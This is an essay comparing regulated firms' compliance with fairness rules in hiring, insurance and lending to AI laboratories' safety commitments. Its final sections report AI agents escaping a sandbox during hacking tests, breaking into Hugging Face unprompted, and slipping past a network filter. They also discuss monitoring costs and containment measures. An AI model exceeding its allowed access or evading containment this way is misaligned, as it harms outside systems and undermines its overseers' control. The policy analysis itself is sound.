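The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review that called the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective".

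The department had examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. These concerned the quality and independence of the audits, their data and methods, and how the companies had published them, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, a blog post by the employment consultants Timko and Schmidt. All 32 companies had published something, so they were probably among the more careful employers. Neither review could show how many others should have published an audit and hadn't.

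The department relied on complaints to find violations, and it received only two about hiring tools in the two years, as Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026) reports. Applicants rarely know that software has rejected them or how much weight the employer gave it. Some complaints may also have been lost, since 75% of the test calls that the comptroller's staff made to the city's 311 helpline never reached the department. An operator told one caller to complain to the employer.

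*Null Compliance* reports that the department had no power to look for violations on its own initiative. The comptroller concluded that the department could look for them but rarely did. The department's staff also hadn't followed its workbook for investigations or asked the city's technology office for help judging possible violations.

The department had told the City Council six months earlier that it was not an expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination and had received no new resources for the work (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). It said it would continue what the commissioner called an "education-first approach".

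### What the city has done since

The department agreed to adopt 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better records, more help from the technology office and stronger reviews of bias audits. But it refused to study why it received so few complaints, set up a process for finding unreported violations, or fully investigate the potential violations the comptroller had identified. Its claim that there was no evidence of widespread violations is hard to rely on because the department had barely looked for them.

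Sam Levine, who had a reputation for aggressive enforcement as head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became the department's commissioner at the start of 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to clients, reports that the department now has more money and staff and a new research division, and that algorithmic decisions are among its priorities. In a speech that autumn, Levine emphasised enforcing existing laws against technology companies, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026).

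New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how these tools affect employees. A bill from May 2026 would create an office in the department to handle complaints about AI, but the office could only recommend penalties.

None of this is a case against an employer. In August 2026, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) still described enforcement as quiet and advised employers not to mistake this for low risk. The city doesn't appear to have announced a fine under the law, though it may have settled cases privately. Levine's department has the means to enforce the law more strictly. If it does, a rise in published audits would show how much employers had been relying on weak enforcement.

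### Colorado's rules for insurers

Colorado's more ambitious law, Senate Bill 21-169, enacted in 2021, bars insurers from using outside consumer data, or algorithms that rely on it, in a way that unfairly discriminates by race, sex, disability or certain other characteristics. Outside data includes credit scores, shopping habits, home ownership and court records.

Under the law, unfair discrimination includes the use of outside data that meets three conditions:

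1. The data correlates with a protected characteristic.
2. Using it leads to disproportionately bad results for the group in question.
3. Those results go beyond what the data's reasonable relationship to the insurance, including losses and costs, would justify.

The third condition lets insurers keep much of their accuracy. Suppose a score based on shopping habits raises Black customers' average premium by 8%. If their claims are also 8% higher, the insurer can argue that the difference is justified. If their claims are only 3% higher, it would struggle to defend the other five points. But a score that overcharges people relative to their claims is also a worse predictor, so correcting it needn't reduce accuracy. The law would make insurers give up much accuracy only if regulators interpreted "reasonable" strictly.

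The state's insurance division began with governance. Its Regulation 10-1-1 took effect in November 2023 and applied to life insurers that use outside data. It requires them to:

- make the board and senior managers responsible for how the company uses outside data and algorithms;
- keep an up-to-date inventory of the data sources and models;
- write policies for designing, testing and monitoring them, and for choosing suppliers;
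- document any tests for unfair discrimination, including the results and what the company did about them;
- report to the division every year.

In October 2025 the division extended the rule to private car insurers and health insurers, with compliance due by July 2026.

The rule requires an insurer to know what it is using and to put someone in charge of it. An insurer with a complete inventory and an attentive board can keep all its prices unless the division decides that one of them breaks the 2021 law itself. An insurer that uses no outside data only has to confirm this to the division. A company could therefore drop a useful data source to avoid the paperwork, much as the employer in the Cornell study stopped using its hiring tools in New York.

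### The numerical test that Colorado hasn't adopted

In September 2023 the division published a draft rule that would have required life insurers to compare their algorithms' results by race. Insurers would have inferred applicants' race with a version of the method that federal regulators applied to car loans, then compared approval rates and premiums between racial groups after adjusting for factors such as age, sex and tobacco use.

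If approval rates differed by more than five percentage points after these adjustments, and chance was an unlikely explanation, the draft would have required a life insurer to test whether particular outside data sources contributed to the gap. An insurer that approved 90% of white applicants and 84% of Black applicants would have had to run this test, but not if it had approved 87% of Black applicants. The draft had a similar limit of 5% for differences in premiums per $1,000 of cover.

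A limit like this would have made a large gap much harder for an insurer to ignore, though it would not have forced the insurer to close it. The division had still not adopted the draft when it extended the governance rule two years later, so life insurers had to describe whatever testing they did but did not have to pass a common test.

No insurer appears to have said publicly that it changed a price or a model because of Colorado's rules. This is only weak evidence that none did, because insurers' filings are confidential and a company has little reason to announce that its old model was unfair. But without public information, nobody outside the state's insurance division can tell whether the rules have reduced discrimination. New York's employers have to publish their audit results, although they can often avoid doing an audit.

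### Adopting a procedure and accepting a cost

A firm can comply fully with the rules requiring bias audits and model inventories without changing how it treats different groups, so high rates of compliance wouldn't show that firms had given up accuracy or profit to be fairer.

The employer that stopped using hiring software in New York did change how it hired, and may have lost time or accuracy as a result. Whether its hiring became fairer is unknown, because human recruiters may be more biased than the software they replace, and the law doesn't require anyone to measure the recruiters' bias.

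Other states have taken different lessons from New York. Since January 2026, Illinois has banned employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, and from using postcodes as a proxy for race or other protected characteristics. Because the ban covers effects, an employer may have to give up a useful variable. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, requires employers to tell people about automated tools but doesn't require bias audits. Cunningham and Witt point out that courts there may consider evidence of testing in discrimination cases. That gives employers a reason to test, though not necessarily to choose a fairer tool.

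Supporters of disclosure and governance rules see them as a necessary first stage, because a regulator can't set a sensible limit on a gap that nobody has measured and many firms don't know what their suppliers' software does. *Null Compliance* reports serious flaws in New York's law but argues that it has begun to build the capacity for regulation. Auditors now do this work, and some employers have had to measure their tools and consider whether they need them. The researchers think this reconsideration is the most likely way for the law to change the industry. The division could similarly use Colorado's inventories to decide which data sources to examine first.

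This defence is plausible, and federal contracting gives it some support. Compliance reviews in the 1970s also began with written plans, and their effects lasted. But the reviewing officers could demand changes to hiring and promotion, while New York's department has hardly inspected anyone.

A law meant as a first stage also needs a second stage. The Cornell researchers suggest possible changes, including a minimum adverse impact ratio, a public collection of all audits, and a definition that covers any tool that scores or ranks applicants, however much weight the employer gives it. They also note that employers might publish more audits if a bad result didn't expose them to lawsuits. Five years after both laws passed, New York still has no minimum ratio. Connecticut borrowed parts of New York's law but left out the audit requirement.

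## What lenders say they do, and what changed when federal enforcers withdrew

New York City's employers have had to test their hiring tools only since 2023, and the city has rarely checked. American banks have tested lending models for bias for much longer, and until 2025 federal examiners regularly inspected the results. Most federal bank regulators have since stopped looking for disparate impact, so lenders' behavior can now show which fairness work they continue under less pressure. The evidence is still incomplete, partly because a lender can change a credit model without telling anyone.

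### Why lenders test their models

Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026), in *The Fair Lending Model*, interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, outside specialists and regulators about how lenders look for discrimination. Every interviewee at a lender covered by the fair lending laws described a unit responsible for compliance. These units review most closely the models that approve loans or set prices. They check for proxies, then measure the gaps between groups, and many look for a fairer model if a gap is large.

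Interviewees said lenders did this work mainly because they might be examined. Bank examiners visit whether or not they suspect discrimination, while the EEOC mostly waits for a worker to complain. A lawyer at one lender said that without the legal risk "we wouldn't even do this review", and that avoiding an unpleasant examination mattered more than avoiding lawsuits. An outside specialist said nobody does the work "out of the good and kindness of their heart". This fits Kalev and Dobbin's finding that inspections changed employers more than lawsuits did.

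People usually describe their own employer favorably, so the lawyer's admission is fairly credible. The specialists are less neutral, since regulation brings them clients. The sample also left out smaller lenders.

Examiners mostly wanted to see a documented search. In one case, LexBlog reports, the consumer bureau's examiners found that credit-card scoring models contributed to gaps, particularly for Black applicants, and directed the lenders to search for less discriminatory models. A lender can meet that demand without adopting an alternative. Interviewees told Black and colleagues that lenders write memos for regulators listing a model's variables, its performance and the reasons for rejecting any alternative. One lender often didn't test models built on ordinary credit data, partly because its staff weren't sure what they would change.

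### How much accuracy lenders say they will give up

The compliance unit advises the business side, which makes the decision. An engineer said an executive may conclude that a fairer model is "not worth the cost" and accept the legal risk of keeping the original. Staff who want the fairer model sometimes appeal to conscience or reputation instead, such as by asking colleagues whether they would want their grandmother to know what the lender was doing.

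Lenders differ most in how much worse a fairer model may perform. Many measure performance with a statistic called KS, which is 0 if a model can't separate people who default from people who repay, and 1 if it separates them perfectly. One specialist described modellers with a baseline of 0.50 who would reject alternatives scoring 0.49, 0.48 and 0.40 because none of them reached 0.50. The lender's rule determines which of these alternatives it could adopt:

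| Largest loss the lender accepts | Lowest acceptable KS | Alternatives that pass |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500 | None |
| 2% of the baseline's score | 0.490 | 0.49 |
| 5% of the baseline's score | 0.475 | 0.49 and 0.48 |

Lenders of all three kinds may exist. A former regulator knew of several that accepted no loss in performance. A few interviewees described firms that build thousands of candidate models and pick the fairest one that performs within 1% or 2% of the best. Relman Colfax, Upstart's monitor, reported that some lenders set a fixed limit on the loss in advance. It gave 5% as an example but didn't name a lender that uses that figure.

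One argument for a 5% limit is consistency. Every model gets worse as the economy and the applicants change, and a lender may tolerate a 5% decline before rebuilding one. If so, the lender can hardly call a 5% loss unacceptable when the purpose is fairness. But the two losses can add up. A model that starts at 0.475 instead of 0.50 and then declines by 5% ends at about 0.45, nearly 10% below the baseline. The lender would have to rebuild sooner or accept a larger total loss.

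In March 2022 the National Community Reinvestment Coalition, an association of community lenders and developers, wrote to the consumer bureau with the research group Upturn and the software company Zest AI. Their letter, *CFPB Tools for Ensuring That Creditors Do Not Rely on Discriminatory Models* (2022), reports that some lenders are willing to use a model that is less accurate than a benchmark, and so perhaps less profitable, if it has less disparate impact. The letter adds that some may want to try this with one or two models before applying it across the company.

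These statements are the closest thing to evidence that lenders have adopted costly fairness measures without being ordered to, but they are thin. A tolerance is only the most a lender would give up, so a lender with a 5% limit may never have given up more than a fraction of a percent. None of the sources names such a lender or measures a loss. The sources also overlap, since Relman Colfax helped to write the 2022 letter, Upturn staff were among Black's co-authors, and Zest AI, which sells software for finding fairer models, took part in FinRegLab's research.

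FinRegLab reported in 2023 that many lenders don't invest much in searching for fairer models, especially if they use traditional methods and data and aren't changing their systems. Many search only if a gap exceeds a threshold they set themselves. The report drew on interviews and on working groups with more than 75 specialists, including lenders.

FinRegLab also found a clearer sacrifice of accuracy. Some lenders said they had left out data from browser cookies, or data on how an application arrived, even though they had found that it helped predict default. Lenders must tell rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision, and they worried that people would find these reasons unfair or intrusive, or that regulators would take an interest. Concerns about both reputation and regulation seem to have influenced them. It is unknown whether leaving out the data narrowed any gap between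 groups.

### The fear of admitting past fault

Some lenders may refuse an improvement that costs them nothing. NCRC and its co-signatories wrote that lenders hesitate to replace a model already in use because the better model could become evidence that the old one was unlawful. Lenders also fear that if they accept lower profit on one model, a regulator could expect the same on every other.

Suppose a lender gets 10,000 Black applicants a year. Its current model approves 45% of them, and a new model with the same accuracy would approve 51%. The old model refuses 600 more people a year, or 3,000 over the five years in which they can sue under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. If each could win $2,000, the lender's exposure is $6 million. If introducing the new model raised the chance of losing a case over those refusals from 1% to 5%, the expected cost would rise by $240,000. After the switch,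 the exposure would shrink each year as old claims expired, whereas a lender that kept its old model would add 600 possible claims every year.

American courts have a rule meant to reduce this fear. A plaintiff generally can't use a later improvement to prove that the defendant was at fault earlier, but may be able to use it to show that the improvement was feasible, if the defendant disputes that. Feasibility is close to what a plaintiff has to show in the last step of a disparate-impact claim, so the rule protects lenders less than it first appears to. It also doesn't stop an examiner from asking why the lender waited.

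Zest AI has a commercial reason to say that fear rather than lack of interest holds its customers back, but a lawyer also told Black and colleagues that testing without a legal mandate can add legal risk. The 2022 letter asked the bureau to say that it might look favourably on lenders that searched for and adopted fairer models, but the bureau had issued no formal guidance on them by the end of 2023.

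### What the federal agencies withdrew

Federal enforcement of disparate impact in lending ended in practice more than a year before the rules changed.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | President Trump orders agencies to eliminate the use of disparate-impact liability as far as the law allows |
| May 2025 | The consumer bureau withdraws 67 guidance documents |
| July 2025 | The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, stops examining for disparate impact |
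| November 2025 | The bureau proposes to remove disparate impact from its credit rules |
| April 2026 | The bureau adopts the proposal |
| July 2026 | The new rule takes effect |

Even before the president's order, the bureau had written in a memo that it would not pursue bias cases based only on statistics. In the spring of 2026 it told Congress that it was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination instead, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). Hinshaw's *The CFPB's Proposed Disparate Impact Amendments to Regulation B*, a law firm's summary, reports that the regulators of credit unions and of many state banks also stopped examining for disparate impact. Among the main bank regulators, only the Federal Reserve had not changed its approach to fair lending examinations, according to Ncontracts (2026), a company that sells compliance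 software.

Under the new rule, a neutral practice violates the Equal Credit Opportunity Act only if a lender uses it as a proxy, intending to help or harm a protected group. The rule also narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit and restricts loan programmes for particular groups. The bureau received about 64,000 comments and did not change its proposal.

Opponents have filed two lawsuits. The National Fair Housing Alliance, the community group Rise Economy and two companies that test lending models, BLDS and SolasAI, filed one in Washington, D.C., on 27 May 2026. They argue that the act itself covers disparate impact and that the bureau failed to justify its change. They didn't ask the judge to suspend the rule in the meantime, so it took effect on 21 July. Written arguments are due to finish on 12 January 2027, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a legal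 blog that expects the case to reach the Supreme Court eventually.

The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second suit in federal court in Massachusetts on 29 October (Rouzer 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

### What lenders have done since

The best evidence of lenders' behaviour comes from the companies that test their models. In the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), BLDS and SolasAI say that clients have reduced spending on their services. Other firms paused contract talks with SolasAI while they waited for the final rule, and the company had to delay raising capital.

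This testimony comes from companies that must show they were harmed in order to sue, and they give no figures and name no clients. Lenders might have moved the work in-house instead of ending it. Still, the claim is plausible because it matches what lenders' own staff said about why they tested. It also suggests that fear of admitting past fault was not the main thing holding lenders back. If it had been, they should have searched more once federal examiners stopped asking questions. However, the bureau now argues that efforts to reduce disparate impact can encourage disparate treatment, which gives lenders a new reason to be wary of searching.

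No lender appears to have announced a return to a less fair credit model, but this is weak evidence that none has gone back to one. BB&T had to tell thousands of car dealers when it restored dealer markups in 2018, whereas a bank can drop a fairer scoring model at its next routine update without telling anyone outside the company.

Some reports that fairness work continues are about regulators, not lenders. American Banker's *Efforts to curb disparate impact continue despite regulatory easing*, an opinion piece, says the idea of curbing disparate impact is flourishing in housing finance, citing federal regulators' plans to accept more kinds of credit score for mortgages.

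The government cannot always release a lender from its promises. In 2022 a bank agreed to pay $13 million to settle allegations that it had avoided lending in minority neighbourhoods, and accepted a five-year consent order. Ncontracts reports that the Justice Department asked to end the order two years early and that the judge refused. Toyota's order ended ahead of schedule in 2018, after the company had met an agreed target.

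Researchers could eventually measure how the federal retreat affected mortgages, because lenders must report each applicant's race and whether they approved the loan. If the Federal Reserve kept its old examinations, the banks it supervises would be a useful comparison group for the year before the new rule took effect. But the Fair Housing Act still allows disparate-impact claims over mortgages, so the best data cover the loans on which legal pressure has eased least. There are no comparable public data for credit cards and personal loans, where lenders have more freedom to change their practices.

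### Why a lender might keep testing

Lawyers and compliance advisers have told lenders that stopping would be risky, but these are predictions about legal risk, not reports of what lenders have done.

One reason is the time limit for lawsuits. Someone denied a loan in December 2026 can sue under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act until December 2031, almost three years into the next presidency. A new administration could restore the old rule and examine decisions made under this one.

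The act weakens this argument because it protects a lender that follows an official rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes the rule down. A lender that stopped testing for disparate impact in August 2026 could try to rely on that protection, although a court might not accept that the new rule required it to stop. The protection doesn't cover claims under the Fair Housing Act or state law.

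Private lawsuits are another reason. Black and colleagues point out that the bureau changed its own rule but not the statute, which courts had consistently read as covering disparate impact. But the people they interviewed worried much less about private suits than about examiners, so private suits are probably a weaker threat.

State enforcement is more substantial. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest Operations agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle a case brought by the Massachusetts attorney general. The state alleged that Earnest's scoring model used the average default rate at each applicant's college, which disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants, and that the company hadn't tested its models for such effects. Earnest did not admit wrongdoing but agreed to set up a system for testing and overseeing its models. The complaint resembles the one against Upstart.

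Leung (2026), in *Fair Lending Compliance in 2026*, a guide from a compliance vendor, stresses that the attorney general relied on existing credit and consumer-protection laws and needed no new law on AI. Leung also lists Massachusetts, New York, New Jersey and California as states that have expanded their fair lending requirements while the federal government has reduced its own. The settlement came less than three months after the president's order, so the state must have begun its investigation before the order and was continuing its own enforcement rather than filling a gap left by the federal government.

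A national lender could respond to one strict state by using a separate model or lending less there, much as life insurers pulled back in Massachusetts after 1884. But a single model for every state is often simpler, so the strictest large state may set the standard for many lenders. If that is why lenders keep testing, the pressure on them has moved from federal enforcers to the states, and their testing is not evidence that they have come to value it.

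### Special purpose credit programmes

A special purpose credit programme, such as the one Upstart proposed, offers loans or better terms to a disadvantaged group. Giving Black applicants a lower rate would normally be disparate treatment, but since 1976 the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has allowed it within a programme that meets a special social need and follows the regulator's standards. Lenders choose whether to run these programmes, and it is clear when the programmes were encouraged and when they were restricted.

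Federal agencies began to promote the programmes at the end of 2020, when the consumer bureau published an advisory opinion explaining how to set one up. The federal housing department followed in December 2021 with guidance on how the programmes fit with the Fair Housing Act. Eight agencies issued a joint statement in February 2022, and the bureau promoted the programmes again that July. By March 2024 many were on the market, according to Relman Colfax.

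Nobody seems to have counted the programmes before or after the encouragement, so it is unclear how much of this growth followed from it. The bureau asserted in 2025 that the programmes were uncommon. The plaintiffs in the Washington case reply that they had only 32 days to comment and no time to survey the market.

Outside groups prompted or helped pay for some of the programmes. Rise Economy negotiated agreements in which banks promised to lend in minority and low-income communities, and several of the agreements provided for such programmes. The National Fair Housing Alliance trained lenders, wrote model programmes and gave grants that supported more than 100 loans. A lender that received a grant may have given up little, and some programmes probably brought in customers worth having. No source gives the cost to lenders.

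The rule that took effect in July 2026 bars for-profit lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy Groups and Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule* (2026), they may still use religion, marital status, age or income from public assistance, under stricter conditions, and programmes run by governments and non-profits are unaffected. Law360's *CFPB Scraps 'Outdated' Credit Access Program Guidelines* reports that the bureau has also withdrawn its 2020 advisory opinion, calling it outdated.

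Lenders that closed race-based programmes after July 2026 had no choice, so the closures are little evidence of what they wanted. The same was true of employers that abandoned race-normed test scores in 1991. What lenders did in the 15 months between the president's order and the new rule is better evidence, because the programmes were still lawful but had lost federal support.

There is little evidence from that period. When Rise Economy encouraged a lender to start a programme for small businesses, the lender replied that the bureau's proposal, which was not yet law at the time, would restrict such programmes, and suggested that Rise Economy raise its concerns with the bureau. The Alliance also says that demand for help with its model programmes has disappeared, though it doesn't say when. Both accounts concern programmes that lenders chose not to start, and neither shows that a lender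 closed one early.

Redesigning a programme to use neighbourhood instead of race, as in Upstart's proposal, can be legally risky, because the new rule still forbids lenders from using a neutral criterion as a proxy with the intention of favouring a racial group. A lender that replaced race with a list of mostly Black neighbourhoods, and kept a memo explaining why, could be accused of doing this. Selecting people by low income would be safer, but would help a different set of borrowers.

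If either court strikes down the rule, race-based programmes would become lawful again while the federal government still opposed them. Restarting a programme then would be much better evidence of a lender's own preferences than offering one in 2022, when eight agencies were encouraging lenders to do so.

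## What this predicts for safety measures at AI laboratories

Most of the federal examiners who kept American lenders searching for fairer models stopped asking about disparate impact in 2025. The companies that build the most capable AI systems have never faced routine examinations of that kind. Since 2023, a few of them, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have still promised safety measures and carried out some costly ones, though Anthropic has withdrawn an important promise. This record covers only three years and comes mostly from the companies' own announcements, but it is enough to begin checking predictions drawn from the experience of lenders, insurers and employers.

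### What safety costs a laboratory

A costly safety measure reduces the risk from an AI system and costs the laboratory speed, capability or revenue. There are four main kinds:

- Delaying a release. The laboratory earns nothing from a finished model while it waits, and rivals can win its customers.
- Pausing training. Laboratories usually begin with pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Reinforcement learning follows, in which the model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever scores well. A pause in either stage can also push back later models.
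- Withholding a capability. Filters that block requests for help with biological weapons also block some harmless questions from paying customers.
- Spending computing power on safety. Chips that monitor one model can't train the next.

OpenAI has published a figure for the last of these. After its models broke into another company's systems in the summer of 2026, it extended its monitoring of models that use tools, such as programs for running code. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the compute needed for monitoring at roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored. (Inference means running a model, as opposed to training it.) With a fixed supply of chips, a team that used 120 units of compute for its work would have 100 left after monitoring, so it would get about 17% less done. The loss across the whole company is smaller, because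 the monitoring covers only the more capable models, and mainly when they use tools.

Laboratories also take process measures, such as publishing risk reports. These reports take staff time, but they don't change a model's release date or abilities unless someone acts on them.

### Few rivals and no agreed measure

BMO lost car loans when it adopted flat fees, but it could try to win them back by changing the fees. An AI laboratory that falls behind may find it harder to recover, because the best models now help to build their successors (recursive self-improvement). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). A six-week delay would use up almost half of a 13-week lead.

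The leading AI companies could also find it easier to agree on limits because there are so few of them. American life insurers numbered in the thousands and needed a committee of regulators to move them to a single mortality table. However, competition law restricts what rivals may agree among themselves.

A harder problem is that nobody has an equivalent of the adverse impact ratio for dangerous AI abilities. Anthropic tried to set similar thresholds but found them much more ambiguous than it had expected, for example in biology (Anthropic, 2026). Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but passing doesn't prove that the risk is high. A longer laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. A company that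 wants to avoid a safety measure can exploit this uncertainty, which also makes it hard for an honest company to convince others that the measure is necessary.

The harms are also different. Regulators could count the borrowers whom Ally had overcharged and send each of them a cheque. The worst outcomes people fear from AI may be very unlikely and very large, with victims no one can identify beforehand. If releasing a model carries a 1-in-10,000 chance of a disaster that does $1 trillion of damage, the expected harm is $100 million. But a company worth $100 billion can lose at most $100 billion, so its own expected loss is only $10 million. If it considers nothing else, it will spend at most a tenth of what the risk justifies.

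Two other differences favour safety. Some customers will pay for a system they trust, whereas few borrowers choose a lender because it treats other borrowers fairly. Engineers at a lender can appeal to a colleague's conscience, but senior AI researchers have more influence because they can be working for a rival within weeks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking recruits who chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Amodei has an obvious interest in this account and names neither the practices nor the companies. Still, the mechanism is plausible in an industry that competes hard for a small number of people.

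### Published frameworks and the laws that followed

The easiest way to comply with New York's and Colorado's rules was to document a system without changing it. If laboratories behave like the firms under those rules, they will probably adopt procedures readily and resist measures that clearly cost them money.

The first half of this prediction holds up well. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorted models by how dangerous their abilities were and listed the safeguards for each level. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a code of practice under the European Union's AI Act then began to require such documents. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary from an AI governance research organisation, the companies' frameworks served as a foundation for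 these laws. The laws therefore mostly required the leading laboratories to do what they already did. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the Californian and European requirements in one document.

The fines are small compared with the cost of a delay. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation. If a law with the same maximum required a six-week delay that cost a laboratory $300 million in sales, the state would have to find more than 300 violations before complying became cheaper than paying the fines. SB 53 also allows the state to fine a company for breaking its own published framework, so a cautious lawyer has reason to recommend promising less in it.

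No laboratory appears to have said that any of these laws made it delay a model. As with Colorado's insurers, this silence is only weak evidence that the laws caused no delays, because a company can change a release date without giving a reason.

The evidence fits less well with the second half of the prediction, that laboratories resist measures with a clear cost. Anthropic's policy led it to build filters that check both what users ask and what the model answers, mainly to stop people with modest resources from making chemical or biological weapons. It turned them on in May 2025 and kept them, and it describes the cost to the company as "reasonable". Its decision resembles that of lenders who accept a fairer model if it is within 1% or 2% of the best. OpenAI's monitoring is a stronger counterexample, since the company published a figure of 20%, which is not small, and went ahead. Upstart,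 by contrast, refused to accept even a slightly less accurate model.

One explanation is that the two measures benefit different people. A fairer model would have helped Upstart's rejected applicants at the expense of its funders. OpenAI's monitoring protects outsiders, but it also protects OpenAI from its own models, which had compromised parts of its research infrastructure. If this is the reason, laboratories will readily adopt measures against dangers that reach them first, such as theft and escaped agents, and less readily adopt measures against dangers that fall on everyone else.

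### Anthropic's promise to pause

Car lenders such as BB&T and Toyota moved back towards their old markups once federal pressure eased. A costly promise that a single laboratory makes is likely to weaken in the same way when its rivals don't match it.

Anthropic's original policy contained such a promise. The company would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its models advanced faster than its ability to protect them (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment.

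Anthropic cited competition as one reason for narrowing its safety pledge. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement reported by Firstpost.

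Anthropic's announcement also gives two reasons that have less to do with rivals. The thresholds are ambiguous, and the safeguards for the highest levels might be impossible for any company to build alone. The announcement cites a report from the research organisation RAND, which found that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies. A company that kept the old promise might therefore have had to stop for years.

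Anthropic also says it could have kept the promise on paper by defining the higher levels so loosely that it could easily comply, but chose not to because this would have undermined the policy's purpose. Some employers in New York may have done the equivalent by deciding that their hiring tools fell outside the law. When a laboratory withdraws a promise openly, outsiders can at least see that it has done so.

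The replacement consists mainly of process measures. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It publishes a roadmap of safety goals that it calls nonbinding, and a risk report every three to six months, which gets outside review in some circumstances. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors". The company had revised the policy three more times by the end of May.

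The comparison with Toyota is imperfect. Toyota changed what borrowers could be charged, whereas Anthropic withdrew a promise that doesn't appear ever to have stopped a training run, and it kept its existing filters. The case shows that competition can weaken a commitment before it becomes expensive, but not that Anthropic stopped doing something that protected people. According to the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders nevertheless concluded that Anthropic had broken its commitments, and they expected it to make no future effort that would much interfere with its business plans.

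### OpenAI's pauses after its agents escaped

Most of the costly fairness measures with a clear date came soon after a complaint, investigation or new rule. OpenAI's safety measures in 2026 followed the same pattern, except that they came after incidents rather than investigations.

During internal tests of hacking ability that summer, OpenAI ran models with reduced safeguards inside a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep them off the internet. The models got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had told them to target it. OpenAI immediately stopped the research runs in which advanced models could execute code or use tools to reach the internet, and resumed each run once it met new security rules.

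On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it tried smaller ones. OpenAI said the new standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told an interviewer that the company's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

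The new controls failed within five weeks. On 20 September an agent practising search tasks on a stored copy of the web found a gap in the filter meant to block outside addresses, and it reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that work resumed on 1 October, after 11 days.

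OpenAI said its safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. The company stopped once that assumption proved false. Such a document is only a process measure unless its failure halts something, as it did here. OpenAI has since argued that developers should have to produce such documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, although its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an aspiration.

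No law required either pause, and there are few examples of insurers, lenders or employers stopping their most valuable work without an order. The pauses are therefore evidence against the view that only outside force makes firms accept a cost, but they don't show that OpenAI acted without pressure. A company whose software breaks into another firm's systems has reason to fear lawsuits, new laws and the loss of customers. Staff had also resigned, and warnings from former researchers had spread widely, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). OpenAI was also short of computing power. By 11 September, demand for its new model, Astra, was so high that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. A company short of chips gives up less by pausing some research, since it can use some of the idle chips to serve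 customers.

The August pause also delayed Astra only briefly. On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model had reached the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability and needed stronger safeguards, and the model was on sale within ten days.

OpenAI's ban on internet access during training has outlasted both pauses. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI恢复最强AI模型训练 切断互联网访问以防意外* (2026), a Chinese report based on Bloomberg's coverage, the ban still applies to OpenAI's most advanced models, and the company said it would keep it until it was confident in its safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, makes the ban part of a wider system that can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. By then the ban had been in place for only about seven weeks, which is too short a time to tell whether it will last.

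### Lawsuits over chatbots

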